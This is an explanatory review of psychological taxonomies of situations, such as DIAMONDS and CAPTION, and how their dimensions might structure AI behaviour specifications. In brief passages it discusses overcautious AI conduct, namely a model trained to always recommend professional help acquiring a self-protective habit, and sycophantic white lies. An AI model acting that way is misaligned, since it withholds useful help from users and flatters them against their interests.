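# Psychological taxonomies of situations as a basis for specifying context-dependent AI behaviour

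## What a psychological situation is, and why AI behaviour must vary with context

A psychological taxonomy of situations is a short list of qualities, such as duty or threat, on which people can score any everyday situation, from a funeral to a wait at a bus stop. Psychologists have published several since 2014. The two broadest are DIAMONDS, which has eight dimensions, and CAPTION, which has seven. Psychologists developed both to explain how people experience situations and behave in them. Companies that build AI models have a related problem, because they must write down how a model should behave, and the right behaviour changes with the situation.

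Suppose a user types "write me a joke about death". In a tool for comedy writers, the model should write the joke, and a timid one would be a failure. On a hospice's website for the newly bereaved, it should probably ask a gentle question first. Both services may run on the same model, which can't tell from the request alone which service the user is on. Even knowing the service isn't always enough. A widower on the bereavement site may be writing a eulogy and want the sort of joke his wife used to tell, and the model would be wrong to refuse him because of the site he is using.

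A behaviour specification is a developer's written account of how an AI model should behave, used in training and evaluation. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution. Neither is a report of what the models do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the text as partly a description and partly a target, usually set no more than about three months ahead of current behaviour.

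We can't handle the joke by listing every context and the right behaviour in each, because there are too many contexts. Even a very crude sorting, by ten kinds of place, ten kinds of company, ten activities and ten moods of the user, gives 10,000 of them. Covering a hundred behaviours in each would take a million entries, and the list might still omit the widower's eulogy. OpenAI makes the same point about training, which always leaves out some rare situations because many of them come to light only once very large numbers of people use a model.

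Rules that ignore context can also cause problems beyond the situations they cover. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) argues that training a model to always recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even when this does the person no good, might teach it a wider habit of protecting itself.

A taxonomy of situations might solve this problem, because a developer could tie behaviour to a few qualities instead of writing the million entries. For instance, the more grief and the less playfulness a situation contains, the more careful the model should be with jokes. We don't yet know whether the qualities psychologists have found are the right ones for this job, and a capable model may not need them. Askell and colleagues generally prefer to cultivate judgement that adapts to new situations, though this makes behaviour somewhat less predictable. OpenAI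 likewise wants models to use judgement when their instructions don't cover a case, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 version.

Some behaviour should stay the same in every context. Under an earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a request to speak like a realistic pirate was enough to lift the default against swearing, but no framing of a request lifts the rule against helping with a bomb. Situation dimensions could therefore help specify only the behaviour that should vary with context.

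### Person and environment

Psychology has a standard formula for the idea that behaviour depends on its surroundings. Kurt Lewin, a German-born psychologist, wrote it down in the 1930s:

B = f(P, E)

In Lewin's formula B = f(P, E), behaviour (B) is some function of the person (P) and the environment (E). The function need not be a sum, so the same change in environment may affect one person's behaviour a great deal and another's hardly at all. Lewin also meant the environment as the person perceives it, so E itself depends on P.

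Lewin was much vaguer about what goes into E, the environment. Halevy, Kreps and De Dreu (2019) recount in *Psychological situations illuminate the meaning of human behavior* how his terms, such as "life space" and "force field", left later psychologists asking what E contains. In 1965 Stanley Milgram, known for his experiments on obedience, was still calling for a language for defining situations. In 2008 the psychologist Harry Reis concluded that the field had no clear and agreed taxonomy of situations.

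Meanwhile, psychologists disagreed about how much P mattered. In his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, Walter Mischel argued that people behave too inconsistently for broad traits to characterise them accurately. According to *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, psychologists with a stake in personality testing disagreed emphatically. Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, concluded that both sides were right about different things. Traits are poor predictors of what someone does at a given moment, because the typical person's behaviour varies a lot, but they predict very well how someone tends to act over long periods. Situations also differ in how much room they leave for personality. *The Social–Cognitive Approach*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, gives the example of a funeral, where almost everyone looks sombre.

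For an AI model, P is the trained model, and E is the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and anything else the model can find out. Fleeson's distinction between trends and moments also applies. A developer wants the model to be honest across millions of conversations, which is a trend, and wants any joke to suit the current conversation, which is a moment. Situation taxonomies are mainly relevant to behaviour in the moment.

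### One meeting, described in three ways

Halevy and colleagues define a psychological situation as the subjective meaning a person gives to what they sense in their immediate surroundings. They shorten this to "understood context", a phrase borrowed from earlier work. They identify three kinds of description along the path to that understanding, and a single work meeting can illustrate all three.

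*Situation cues* are observable facts about who is there, where, when, and what they are doing. For example, at nine on a Tuesday morning, six people sit around a table with laptops open, a manager stands beside a screen that shows falling sales, and one of the six has her arms crossed.

*Situation characteristics* are the psychological qualities people perceive in a situation. The six people in the meeting might say that there is work to get through and that somebody may get the blame. On a scale from 1 to 7, they might give the meeting 6 for duty, 5 for adversity and 1 for mating, the DIAMONDS term for romantic or sexual opportunity. The meeting's *situation profile* is the complete list of such scores, one for each dimension of a taxonomy. A *situation class* is a named type of situation, such as "sales review".

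Researchers can test how cues affect a situation's perceived characteristics. In a study by Gerpott and colleagues, cited by Halevy and colleagues, people inferred more conflict when they saw someone with crossed arms, and more power and certainty from someone standing than from someone seated. So the manager's posture and crossed arms are probably raising the adversity score. But two people can interpret the same cues differently. A new recruit may see a threat where a colleague who has sat through forty of these reviews sees routine. Halevy and colleagues accept this variation but note that reality constrains how people can read a situation, and that groups often agree on a shared reading.

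The variation poses a problem for specification writers, because somebody has to decide whose scores count. An AI model also has fewer cues than people who are present. OpenAI notes that its assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation. The model on the bereavement site receives a line of text and perhaps a developer's instruction that describes the service, but it cannot see the user's face.

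Cues are easier to observe than characteristics, and classes are easier to name, but Halevy and colleagues argue that people most readily think and talk about situations in terms of characteristics. They quote a 1980 study by Battistich and Thompson, which found that college students told social situations apart more by relationships, uncertainty and feelings than by the physical setting or the activity. They also compare cues, characteristics and classes to "kitchen chair", "chair" and "furniture", with "chair" as the everyday middle level. This comparison is weaker support, because crossed arms are not a kind of adversity in the way that a kitchen chair is a kind of chair, and people use nouns like "party" at least as easily as "fairly high in sociality".

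A more practical argument for using characteristics in a specification is that they can separate cases that share a class. "Bereavement service" covers both the user in fresh shock and the widower with his eulogy. A score for how appropriate a light tone is would distinguish the two, provided the model can work out the score.

### What people do, what they approve of, and what a model ought to do

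Suppose that most people in the meeting read messages under the table while a colleague presents, but when asked how appropriate this is, they rate it 2 on a scale from 0 to 9. Reading messages is then common even though people disapprove of it. Someone predicting what people in the meeting will do should expect them to read messages, but a newcomer who asks how to behave needs to know that the others consider it inappropriate.

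To decide whether an AI model taking the minutes should record who was on their phone, somebody has to weigh the presenter's interest in a fair hearing against the others' interest in not having software inform on them. The frequency of phone use and the disapproval of it don't settle the question, because both concern what people do, and the model has a different job.

What people approve of can also conflict with what a model ought to do. Most people would probably think it kind to tell a nervous presenter that a mediocre talk went well. OpenAI wants its models to be polite but not to tell white lies that could amount to sycophancy, meaning flattery at the expense of the user's real interests. A model can reasonably be held to a different standard from a colleague, because a colleague's white lie reaches one person, who knows the colleague and can discount it, while a model with the same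 habit would flatter everyone who asked.

Three questions need separate answers: what people usually do, what people judge appropriate, and what an AI model ought to do. Evidence about the first two is relevant to the third, since a model built without information about human norms will offend people by mistake. But that evidence can't settle how the model ought to behave. On ethics and values, OpenAI writes that "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make", and surveys of what people do or approve of can't determine those tradeoffs either.

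### The statistics

The studies rely on a handful of statistical ideas. Factor analysis is the one that produces the dimensions. Researchers ask people to score many situations on many questionnaire items, such as "a job needs to be done", and look for items that rise and fall together. If situations that score high on that item also score high on "others are counting on me" and "details matter", a single underlying quantity may account for all three. That quantity is a factor. In the simplest case the model behind the method is

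item score = loading × factor score + remainder

where the loading expresses how closely the item follows the factor. With several factors, each adds a term of its own. The computer finds the groupings, but researchers choose the items, settle how many factors to keep and give them names like Duty. A quality that no item asks about cannot turn up as a factor.

The other ideas are about how well one set of numbers predicts another, and a small invented example can show them all. People rate how fitting each of two behaviours is in each of two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 9 (entirely). Each of these scores is an appropriateness rating, and each pairing of a behaviour with a situation is a situated behaviour. The predictions in brackets use only how fitting each behaviour is, and how permissive each situation is, on average.

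| | At a party | At a funeral |
|---|---|---|
| Laughing | 8 (7) | 2 (3) |
| Talking | 8 (9) | 6 (5) |

The four ratings average 6. Laughing averages 5, one point below that, and the funeral averages 4, two points below. Without any further information the best guess for laughing at a funeral is therefore 6 − 1 − 2 = 3. The true rating is 2. The missing point is the *interaction*, the part of a rating that comes from the particular pairing of behaviour and situation and from neither alone. (The funeral's low average has a name as well: a situation in which few behaviours count as appropriate has high *situational constraint*, or situational strength.)

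*Mean absolute error* is the average size of a miss, regardless of direction. Every prediction in the table misses by one point, so the mean absolute error is 1.

*Variance* measures how far the ratings spread: take each rating's distance from the average, square it, and average the squares. Here that gives (4 + 16 + 4 + 0) / 4 = 6. The squared misses average 1. The share of variance the predictions explain, written R², is

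R² = 1 − (average squared miss ÷ variance) = 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83

Of the 6 units of variance, the situation accounts for 4, the behaviour for 1 and the interaction for 1. In real data, the interaction's share also includes noise and disagreement between raters, so researchers need several ratings of each pairing to tell a true interaction from chance.

*Correlation*, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. The correlation between the predictions and the ratings in the table is about 0.91. Its square, 0.83, equals R², as it always does for a prediction of this kind fitted to the same data. Squaring makes modest correlations look smaller. For example, an r of 0.3 corresponds to 9% of the variance.

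Correlation ignores the overall level of the ratings. If an AI model put every rating in the table exactly two points too low, its correlation with the human ratings would be 1, but its mean absolute error would be 2 and its R² only 0.33. The model would rank behaviours correctly but be too strict in every case, so a high correlation alone is weak evidence that a model's ratings match people's sense of what is fitting.

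The hard part of writing a specification is the interaction between behaviour and situation. A writer can state in one line that funerals are strict and in another that jokes need care, but whether a joke about death is appropriate depends on the combination of the behaviour and the situation.

### The kinds of study

Seven kinds of study bear on whether situation dimensions could structure a specification. Because they answer different questions, a good result in one does not guarantee a good result in another. For example, a dimension might predict what people do but be a poor predictor of what they approve of. Deciding what a model ought to do still requires a judgement about values, but experiments can test whether a model behaves more as its developer intended when that decision is expressed in terms of situation dimensions.

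| Kind of study | What happens in it | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire studies | People score situations on many items, and researchers look for factors | Which qualities do people distinguish in situations? |
| Studies of reading the dimensions | People or programs estimate the scores from observable facts or text | Can an outsider recover a situation's profile from its cues? |
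| Diary studies | People record their situations and their behaviour in daily life | How well do the dimensions predict what people do? |
| Rating studies | People rate how fitting various situated behaviours are | What do people judge appropriate, and how much of it is interaction? |
| Surveys across societies | People in many countries rate the same situated behaviours | How far do judgements of appropriateness differ between societies? |
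| Cross-cultural tests of the dimensions | People in different countries complete the same situation questionnaire | Do the dimensions mean the same thing in different groups? |
| AI experiments | Researchers test models with situation dimensions, or with other methods | Do the dimensions improve what a model predicts or does? |

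## Questionnaire studies that produced the situation dimensions

Psychologists derived DIAMONDS, the earliest of the recent taxonomies, from a questionnaire called the Riverside Situational Q-sort (RSQ). The RSQ comes from the Riverside Accuracy Project, a laboratory at the University of California, Riverside. Psychologists there already had one set of items for describing persons and another for describing behaviour, and they modelled the RSQ on the set for persons, Jack Block's California Adult Q-sort.

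The Riverside Accuracy Project's *Riverside Situational Q-sort Version 2.0* has 81 items. Some are plain, such as "A job needs to be done", while others take a little social sense to judge, such as "Others present might have conflicting or hidden motives". Many refer to "P", the person whose situation it is.

Morse, Neel and colleagues (2015), in *Renovating Situation Taxonomies*, had 201 undergraduates use these items four times each. Each time, the student wrote on an index card what they had been doing at a given time the day before, say 2 p.m., then placed every item in one of nine categories, from 1 (extremely uncharacteristic of the situation) to 9 (extremely characteristic). The researchers set the number of items per category in advance, with few at the ends and many in the middle. For 81 items, the quotas might be 3, 6, 10, 13, 17, 13, 10, 6 and 3.

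The quotas stop people from rating every item as very characteristic, because moving one item up means moving another down. But they also give every sort the same average, so a Q-sort can show that a dinner was more playful than tense, but not that a family row was more intense overall than a wait for a bus. A rule that an AI should stop joking when adversity is above 5 needs scores on an absolute scale, which the later short questionnaires provide.

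### From 89 items to eight dimensions

Rauthmann, Gallardo-Pujol and colleagues (2014), in *The Situational Eight DIAMONDS*, used a longer, 89-item RSQ. According to Morse and colleagues, the participants were college students in Austria, Germany, Spain and the United States, who described the situation they had been in at 7 p.m. the previous day. The factor analysis had to use a few factors to account for the correlations within all 3,916 pairs of items.

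Situations sampled at seven in the evening are likely to include dinners, homework and time with friends, but few job interviews or medical appointments. Students are also at an age when many people are looking for a partner, which may have helped Mating emerge as a separate dimension.

No formula settles how many factors to keep. Each additional factor accounts for a little more of the correlations, but eventually the next one is too small or unclear to interpret. An earlier analysis by Sherman, Nave and Funder of undergraduates' RSQ descriptions had produced seven types of situation, including "social", "recreating" and "unpleasant", so the number eight doesn't follow automatically from using the RSQ. Rauthmann and colleagues supported their eight dimensions largely by showing that different raters agreed on them, that observable cues were related to them, and that they predicted a range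 of behaviours. These results are a good reason to keep each of the eight, but they don't rule out a ninth.

The eight dimensions follow, each with an item from a later short questionnaire and an everyday situation that would probably score high.

- Duty is how far the situation requires people to complete tasks or meet obligations ("A job needs to be done"). Example: finishing a tax return the night before the deadline.
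- Intellect is how far it stimulates or demands thought ("Information needs to be deeply processed"). Example: a university seminar.
- Adversity is threat, criticism or domination ("I am being criticized"). Example: a manager telling an employee off.
- Mating is romantic or sexual opportunity ("Potential sexual or romantic partners are present"). Example: a first date.
- pOsitivity is how pleasant and easy the situation is ("The situation is playful"). Example: a snowball fight.
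- Negativity is how far it could produce bad feelings of any sort ("The situation could elicit stress"). Example: waiting for the result of a biopsy.
- Deception is the possibility of lying, disloyalty or sabotage ("It is possible to deceive someone"). Example: buying a used car from a stranger.
- Sociality is how far it allows or calls for friendly contact ("Close personal relationships are important or can develop"). Example: dinner with old friends.

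The biopsy example shows how two similar-sounding dimensions, Adversity and Negativity, differ. The wait is frightening even if everyone at the clinic is kind, so it scores high on Negativity but low on most of Adversity.

### Do raters agree?

A person's ratings of their own evening partly reflect the person, so the dimensions describe situations only if different people rate the same situation similarly. Rauthmann and colleagues found substantial agreement. Morse and colleagues summarise earlier RSQ research that also found that people generally perceive a situation's characteristics similarly, although personality and gender each make some difference.

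Researchers often express agreement as an alpha, which in its standardised form is

α = k × r̄ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r̄)

where k is the number of raters and r̄ is the average correlation between any two of them. Alpha estimates how reliable the raters' combined score is, so it rises with the number of raters even if they agree no better.

Morse and colleagues asked three experts on human motives to sort the RSQ for seven typical situations, such as one that would make somebody look for a mate. Alpha was between .79 and .89 for six of the situations, but only .66 for mate retention, which means keeping a partner and deterring rivals. With three raters, an alpha of .83 implies an average correlation of about .62 between any two of them, and an alpha of .66 implies about .39. The experts shared a theory and were imagining textbook cases, so ordinary people describing an ambiguous evening could well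 agree less. A developer who wants dependable scores for a situation should therefore average the ratings of several people.

### The short version and its overlaps

Sorting 89 items is slow, so the researchers cut the RSQ to 32 items (the RSQ-8) and then to 24 (the S8*). *Measuring the Situational Eight DIAMONDS Characteristics of Situations* describes the second cut, which left three items for each dimension. Six of the 24 items are new. In the German documentation, *S8*, Rauthmann and Sherman (2017) compare 52 correlations from each version and find them almost identical, so the shorter questionnaire seems to lose little.

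The alpha formula also works for items, with k as the number of items in a scale. *Online Supplemental Material C*, which accompanies the S8*, gives these reliabilities:

Duty .89, Intellect .86, Negativity .86, Sociality .85, pOsitivity .80, Deception .80, Adversity .78, Mating .62.

The three Mating items have an average intercorrelation of .35, which gives the scale a reliability of 3 × .35 ÷ (1 + 2 × .35) = .62. Six items of the same quality would raise it to about .76. Reliability is low partly because the scale is short and partly because its items mix different content, since physical attractiveness can matter at a modelling job where nobody is looking for a partner. A single Mating score from the S8* is too noisy to rely on heavily.

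The supplement's table gives two correlations for each pair of scales. The raw correlation is below the diagonal. The figure above the diagonal estimates what the correlation would be if both scales were perfectly reliable, and equals the raw correlation divided by the square root of the product of the two scales' alphas. For Adversity and Negativity, the raw correlation is .46, and .46 ÷ √(.78 × .86) = .56, which matches the entry above the diagonal. The raw and corrected correlations are .37 and .47 for Adversity and Deception, and .31 and .38 for Negativity and Deception.

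Even after correction, Adversity and Negativity share only about 31% of their variance (.56 squared). The raw figures matter more to someone using S8* scores, because those scores still contain the noise. On either set of figures, separate rules for the two dimensions would often apply to the same situation. Cases like the biopsy, where only one dimension is high, would show whether two rules were worth having.

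Some other overlaps are larger. pOsitivity and Sociality correlate .51 raw and .61 corrected, presumably because students' pleasant evenings mostly involve other people. Sociality and Mating are also hard to separate. The Sociality item about close personal relationships correlates .58 with the Mating scale, slightly higher than two of Mating's own three items. A high Mating score could therefore come from a warm evening among friends, and a model that interpreted it as romantic might respond inappropriately.

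### CAPTION: dimensions from film dialogue

Parrigon, Woo, Tay and Wang (2017) instead used the lexical approach, which assumes that if a quality of situations matters to people, their language will have words for it. In *The Lexical Approach to Situations*, Parrigon (2017) argues that this approach is probably the way to develop a taxonomy that psychologists have sought for decades.

The words came from the subtitles of American films made between 1900 and 2007. *Integration of the DIAMONDS and CAPTION situation taxonomies* (2024) gives the total as about 50 million adjectives, but that must be the size of the whole collection, because English has far fewer adjectives. According to Halevy and colleagues, Parrigon's team found thousands of adjectives that might describe a situation and cut the list with the help of experts and lay raters. The team then used statistical methods to reduce the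 remaining adjectives to seven dimensions. Afterward, it wrote a short questionnaire and used neural-network models to check the dimensions against a large sample of naturally occurring language.

- Complexity is how hard the situation is to process ("analytical", "scholarly"), as in a lecture on tax law.
- Adversity is how draining it is ("exhausting", "stressful"), as in moving house in a heatwave.
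- Positive valence is warmth and intimacy ("loving", "affectionate"), as when a family visits a newborn.
- Typicality is how routine it is ("regular", "normal"), as on the morning commute.
- Importance is how far it helps people reach their goals ("effective", "beneficial"), as in a good training session.
- humOr is how amusing it is ("silly", "funny"), as at a pantomime.
- Negative valence is how harmful or disgusting it is ("malicious", "repulsive"), as when a gang bullies a child.

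Some of these names are misleading. Adversity means exhaustion and stress in CAPTION, but criticism, threat and blame in DIAMONDS, so moving house would score high on the CAPTION scale and perhaps low on the DIAMONDS one. Importance is also narrower than it sounds. Its sample adjectives, such as "effective", are closer to "useful" than to "momentous", so a funeral might score low on it. A specification that used either word would need to name the questionnaire it came from.

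Parrigon's team also compared how well the two taxonomies predicted people's feelings in a situation. CAPTION explained more of the variance in most outcomes, including good and bad mood, self-esteem and intrinsic motivation. DIAMONDS was better only at predicting whether people's need for control was satisfied. CAPTION's own developers ran the comparison, and it probably favoured their scales, since someone who calls a situation "loving" or "exhausting" is already revealing a lot about their mood.

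Parrigon discusses three concerns about using adjectives to derive situation dimensions: the evaluative nature of language, whether single terms are adequate, and whether the results hold across cultures. The RSQ item about whether others may need or are requesting advice from P illustrates the concern about single terms. It is nearly always true for a chatbot, but no common English adjective for a situation expresses it.

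### Five other taxonomies

Between 2015 and 2020 other teams published five more taxonomies. Together with DIAMONDS and CAPTION they contain 43 dimensions.

| Taxonomy | Dimensions | Source material | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMONDS (2014) | Duty, Intellect, Adversity, Mating, pOsitivity, Negativity, Deception, Sociality | 89 RSQ items, modelled on a personality measure | Explain how personality shows in behaviour |
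| Situational Affordances for Adaptive Problems (2015) | Self-protection, disease avoidance, affiliation, kin care, mate seeking, mate retention, status | An evolutionary theory of social motives | Identify which evolved problems a situation raises |
| CAPTION (2017) | Complexity, Adversity, Positive valence, Typicality, Importance, humOr, Negative valence | English adjectives in film subtitles | Find the qualities of situations that ordinary language marks |
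| Situational Interdependence Scale (2018) | Mutual dependence, conflict of interests, future interdependence, information certainty, power | Interdependence theory | Explain social interaction |
| Situation Five (2019) | Outcome expectancy, briskness, cognitive load, psychological and physical load, lack of stimuli | German adjectives | Measure how people perceive situations, alongside their personality |
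| Big Five framework (2019) | Positive affect and affiliation, negative affect, achievement, dominance and aggression, situation strength | Situations that people listed freely, and laboratory situations | Link perceived situations to behaviour |
| Situation Six (2020) | Negativity, Positivity, Familiarity, Demandingness, Oddness, Straightforwardness | Hebrew adjectives | Find dimensions that hold in more than one language |

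The taxonomy of adaptive problems and the interdependence scale start from a theory. Evolutionary psychologists propose that people have seven basic social motives, and the taxonomy has one dimension for each. Situations that differ in theory may still be hard to tell apart. When the three experts in the study by Morse and colleagues used the RSQ to describe typical situations for the seven motives, their descriptions for self-protection and disease avoidance correlated .74, and those for affiliation and mate seeking correlated .61.

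Interdependence theory concerns how people's outcomes depend on each other. A couple choosing a holiday are mutually dependent, and their interests conflict if one wants mountains and the other a beach. They will also live together afterwards, which is future interdependence. When a landlord decides whether to renew a lease, the tenant's outcome depends on the landlord much more than the landlord's depends on the tenant, which the scale counts as power. DIAMONDS and CAPTION have no dimension for power, although the RSQ has an item about it. Leaving power out could matter for an AI model, because advice on wording a complaint to a landlord depends a good deal on whether the landlord can evict the tenant.

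*The situation six* (Oreg, Edwards and Rauthmann, 2020) is the most thorough of the later lexical studies. A broadly representative sample of Israelis used Hebrew adjectives to describe situations during their daily lives, which avoids the bias of asking only students, and only about seven in the evening. Three further studies confirmed the six-dimensional structure with English adjectives and American participants. Familiarity, one of the six dimensions, resembles CAPTION's Typicality, and neither has an obvious counterpart in DIAMONDS.

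Griffo and Colvin (2019), in *An Exploration of Subjective Situation Dimensions Associated With Situation-Specific Behavior*, found that participants' scores on the study's five dimensions changed when the researchers altered characteristics of laboratory situations. The dimensions also correspond closely to the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness).

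### Attempts to merge them

Seven competing lists are hard to build on, so Rauthmann and Sherman began by comparing DIAMONDS with CAPTION. *The description of situations* (2018) found five dimensions that recur in both. Scales that should match across the two taxonomies correlated between .47 and .69 on average, while scales that should not match correlated between .18 and .30. Comparisons between questionnaires for the Big Five traits typically produce results no better than these.

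Still, a correlation of .47 means that two supposedly matching scales share only 22% of their variance, and one of .69 means they share 48%. The .47 is about the same as the raw correlation between Adversity and Negativity on the S8*, which are meant to measure different things. The matching scales are therefore related but not equivalent, and scores on one taxonomy should not be converted into scores on the other.

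According to *Integration of the DIAMONDS and CAPTION situation taxonomies*, the five common domains were threats, stress, tasks, processing (the need for careful thought) and fun. Sociality, Mating and Typicality did not clearly fit any of them. In 2019 Rauthmann and Sherman factor-analysed both taxonomies together and found seven domains, five that resembled the earlier ones plus sociality and typicality.

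Also in 2019, Rauthmann and Horstmann sorted all 43 dimensions from the seven taxonomies into six domains:

- threat, when something outside endangers people
- stress, when people have to cope with negative events
- tasks, when there is work to do
- processing, when the situation calls for thought
- fun, when people can enjoy themselves
- mundane, when the situation is everyday routine

They relied on similar meanings and on correlations from earlier studies. No team has run one factor analysis on all 43 dimensions, and *Integration of the DIAMONDS and CAPTION situation taxonomies* doubts that a single study could, given the sample it would need. That paper merges only DIAMONDS and CAPTION, in a Korean sample. A more recent article in *Psychological Science*, *The Structure of Social Situations*, still describes the existing frameworks as "partial" and "nonintegrated".

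The six domains summarise what people notice reasonably well, but they leave out distinctions that a specification would need. For example, they include no separate social domain. They also have no separate domain for deception, so an angry customer and a polite fraudster might both count as threats, although a model should probably apologise to the customer and refuse the fraudster.

The number of dimensions also depends on how finely one divides them. Rauthmann has proposed that pOsitivity and Negativity sit above the other six DIAMONDS dimensions, which would then describe the different ways a situation can be good or bad. He places Intellect under both, which makes sense because a person can enjoy one exam and dread another.

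### Are the dimensions just the items that went in?

A sceptic could say that these studies only recover what the researchers put into the questionnaires, since asking four questions about lying will produce a factor for lying. Harry Reis raised a related worry in 2008, before any of the seven taxonomies existed, writing that taxonomies without theory can be "about as intellectually satisfying as the Land's End catalog".

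The differences between DIAMONDS and CAPTION give this objection considerable support. The 81-item RSQ has at least four items about deceit, sabotage, trust or hidden motives, and Deception became a dimension of DIAMONDS. It has one item about humour, and humour became part of pOsitivity. It has no items about whether a situation is routine or familiar, and DIAMONDS has no dimension like Typicality. CAPTION, which was built from adjectives, has Typicality and humOr but not Deception. Horstmann, Ziegler and Ziegler (2018) use three recent taxonomies to illustrate that the way researchers construct a taxonomy affects the result.

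In a study that Halevy and colleagues describe, people recalled a time when they had set others against each other. One participant had used gossip and jokes to turn a friend against a rival for parts in student films. Such situations scored higher on both Deception and humOr than situations in which people had made introductions or settled quarrels. Each taxonomy includes only one of these two dimensions, so either questionnaire alone would have missed one of the differences.

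Very different starting materials led to overlapping dimensions, which would be unlikely if the factors merely reflected the items chosen. American film dialogue and a questionnaire modelled on a personality test both produced dimensions for hard thinking, unpleasantness and enjoyment, and the Hebrew adjectives produced Negativity, Positivity and Demandingness. People's mood while answering can't fully explain the agreement either, because a general good or bad mood would also have raised the correlations between scales that shouldn't match, and those stayed low.

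The reply is strong for the recurring domains but weak for everything else. Even the recurring domains are open to doubt, because several resemble the Big Five. People may really perceive situations much as they perceive persons, or the resemblance may come from the personality test on which the RSQ was based. CAPTION overlaps with the same traits even though its developers started from film subtitles, which suggests that the personality test isn't the whole explanation. But they still used English adjectives, many of which describe people as readily as situations.

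The dimensions found in a questionnaire study depend on its items, so the absence of a vulnerability dimension from DIAMONDS doesn't show that people fail to perceive vulnerability. A developer who needs that dimension for a specification could write several items about how vulnerable the user is, then test whether raters agree on them and whether they add anything to the existing scales.

### None of the taxonomies was built to capture norms

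All seven teams asked what situations are like, and none set out to measure which behaviours people consider appropriate in them. The Duty dimension comes close, but it measures whether there is something to do, and a situation with no task, such as a minute's silence, can have very strict rules.

A small minority of the RSQ's 81 items concern norms. One is about whether talking is "permitted, invited, or conventionally expected", another is about limits on behaviour, and a third is about pressure to conform. No factor for norms emerged from the longer version. In 1976, Lawrence Pervin had found a dimension running from "constrained" to "free" when he analysed people's descriptions of their own situations, feelings and behaviour. Halevy and colleagues note that situational strength is missing from both DIAMONDS and CAPTION, and they leave open whether it belongs within one of the existing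 dimensions or above them all.

Of the seven frameworks, only Griffo and Colvin's has situation strength as a separate dimension. This is the closest any of them comes to covering norms, but strength is how much a situation constrains people, not which behaviours it allows. A funeral and an airport security check both leave little room for choice, but a quiet joke about the dead man might comfort the mourners, while a passenger who jokes about a bomb could be arrested.

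## Studies of reading situation dimensions from observable facts and text

A model can follow a rule such as "drop the jokes when adversity is high" only if it can estimate how much adversity there is. Researchers can get this score by giving the people in the situation a questionnaire, but an AI model usually has to infer it from a few lines of text and perhaps the time of day. *Towards Social Situation Awareness in Support Agents* (2021) proposed using the DIAMONDS dimensions in software that supports people in daily life, and several teams have tested how well software can estimate these dimensions.

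Some tests compare the software's estimate with what the person in the situation reported, and others with the average rating of outsiders who read about it. A new recruit who feels threatened in a routine sales review would rate the review high on adversity, while outsiders would rate it low. An AI model could use both kinds of rating. The recruit's own perception matters more when the model decides how gently to talk to him, while the outsiders' view is a better guide to whether his manager has treated him badly.

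### Phones and tweets

*Snapshots of Daily Life* (Schoedel, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) used people's own reports of their situations. For two weeks in the summer of 2020, 455 adults in Germany answered short phone questionnaires two to four times a day, stating only whether each DIAMONDS dimension applied to their current situation. An app logged their calls, app use, location, movement and music, and the emotional tone of the words they typed. The researchers turned these logs into 1,356 cues, most of them covering the half hour before and after a questionnaire. They then dropped cues that were mostly missing, hardly varied or duplicated others, which left 136. The final data covered 9,790 situations.

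The researchers then trained statistical models to predict the answers from the cues. They trained on about 90% of the participants, tested on the rest, and repeated this with different splits. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC). For duty, this is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen situation that a participant marked as containing duty than to a randomly chosen one marked as not containing it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. They also report phi, the ordinary correlation between the predicted and actual yes-or-no answers.

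In *Situations in 140 Characters*, Serfass and Sherman (2015) had used outsiders' ratings. Groups of four undergraduates rated 5,000 tweets on the eight dimensions, from 0 to 4. The researchers trained models on three quarters of the tweets, using counts of words in categories such as work and anger. They then correlated the models' estimates for the remaining tweets with the students' average ratings.

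| Dimension | Share of phone-study situations | AUC, phone cues | Phi, phone cues | Correlation, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 47.1% | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Intellect | 26.8% | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Adversity | 4.6% | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Mating | 28.2% | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| pOsitivity | 72.8% | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Negativity | 18.6% | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Deception | 3.3% | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
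| Sociality | 56.8% | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.61 |

In the phone study, five dimensions were predictable: Duty, Intellect, Mating, Sociality and, barely, pOsitivity. The effects are small. Even for Duty, a phi of 0.30 corresponds to only 9% of the variance.

The models did not reliably beat chance for Adversity, Negativity or Deception, although phone data may still carry a weak signal about Negativity and Deception. Deception's AUC was slightly higher than pOsitivity's, but it varied widely from one test to the next because only about 320 of the 9,790 situations contained any deception. Negativity would have passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance but failed the study's much stricter threshold of 0.1%. Adversity's AUC was 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

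Text was clearly better than phone data for estimating Negativity, because people often tweet that they are fed up but their location rarely shows it. Adversity and Deception remained the hardest to estimate, followed closely by Intellect. Part of the improvement may come from ratings that were easier to predict, though, because the students rated exactly the same words the models saw, whereas the phone users rated situations that their phones only partly captured.

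### Mostly the clock and the map

The most informative phone cues were about time and place. For Duty, the strongest cue was whether it was the weekend (a standardised weight of −0.38), followed by whether it was evening (−0.34), how close the person came to their workplace, and whether they were at home (−0.20). The strongest cues for Intellect were nearly the same. Mating had the reverse pattern, with positive weights for evenings and weekends. The best cue for Sociality was being away from home. Phone calls and messages did little to help predict Sociality, perhaps because people put their phones away when they are in company.

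These cues produce sensible averages but poor judgements of individual cases. Only 0.4% of the situations the model labelled as containing duty fell on a weekend, so the model would very probably miss the duty in a nurse's Saturday night shift.

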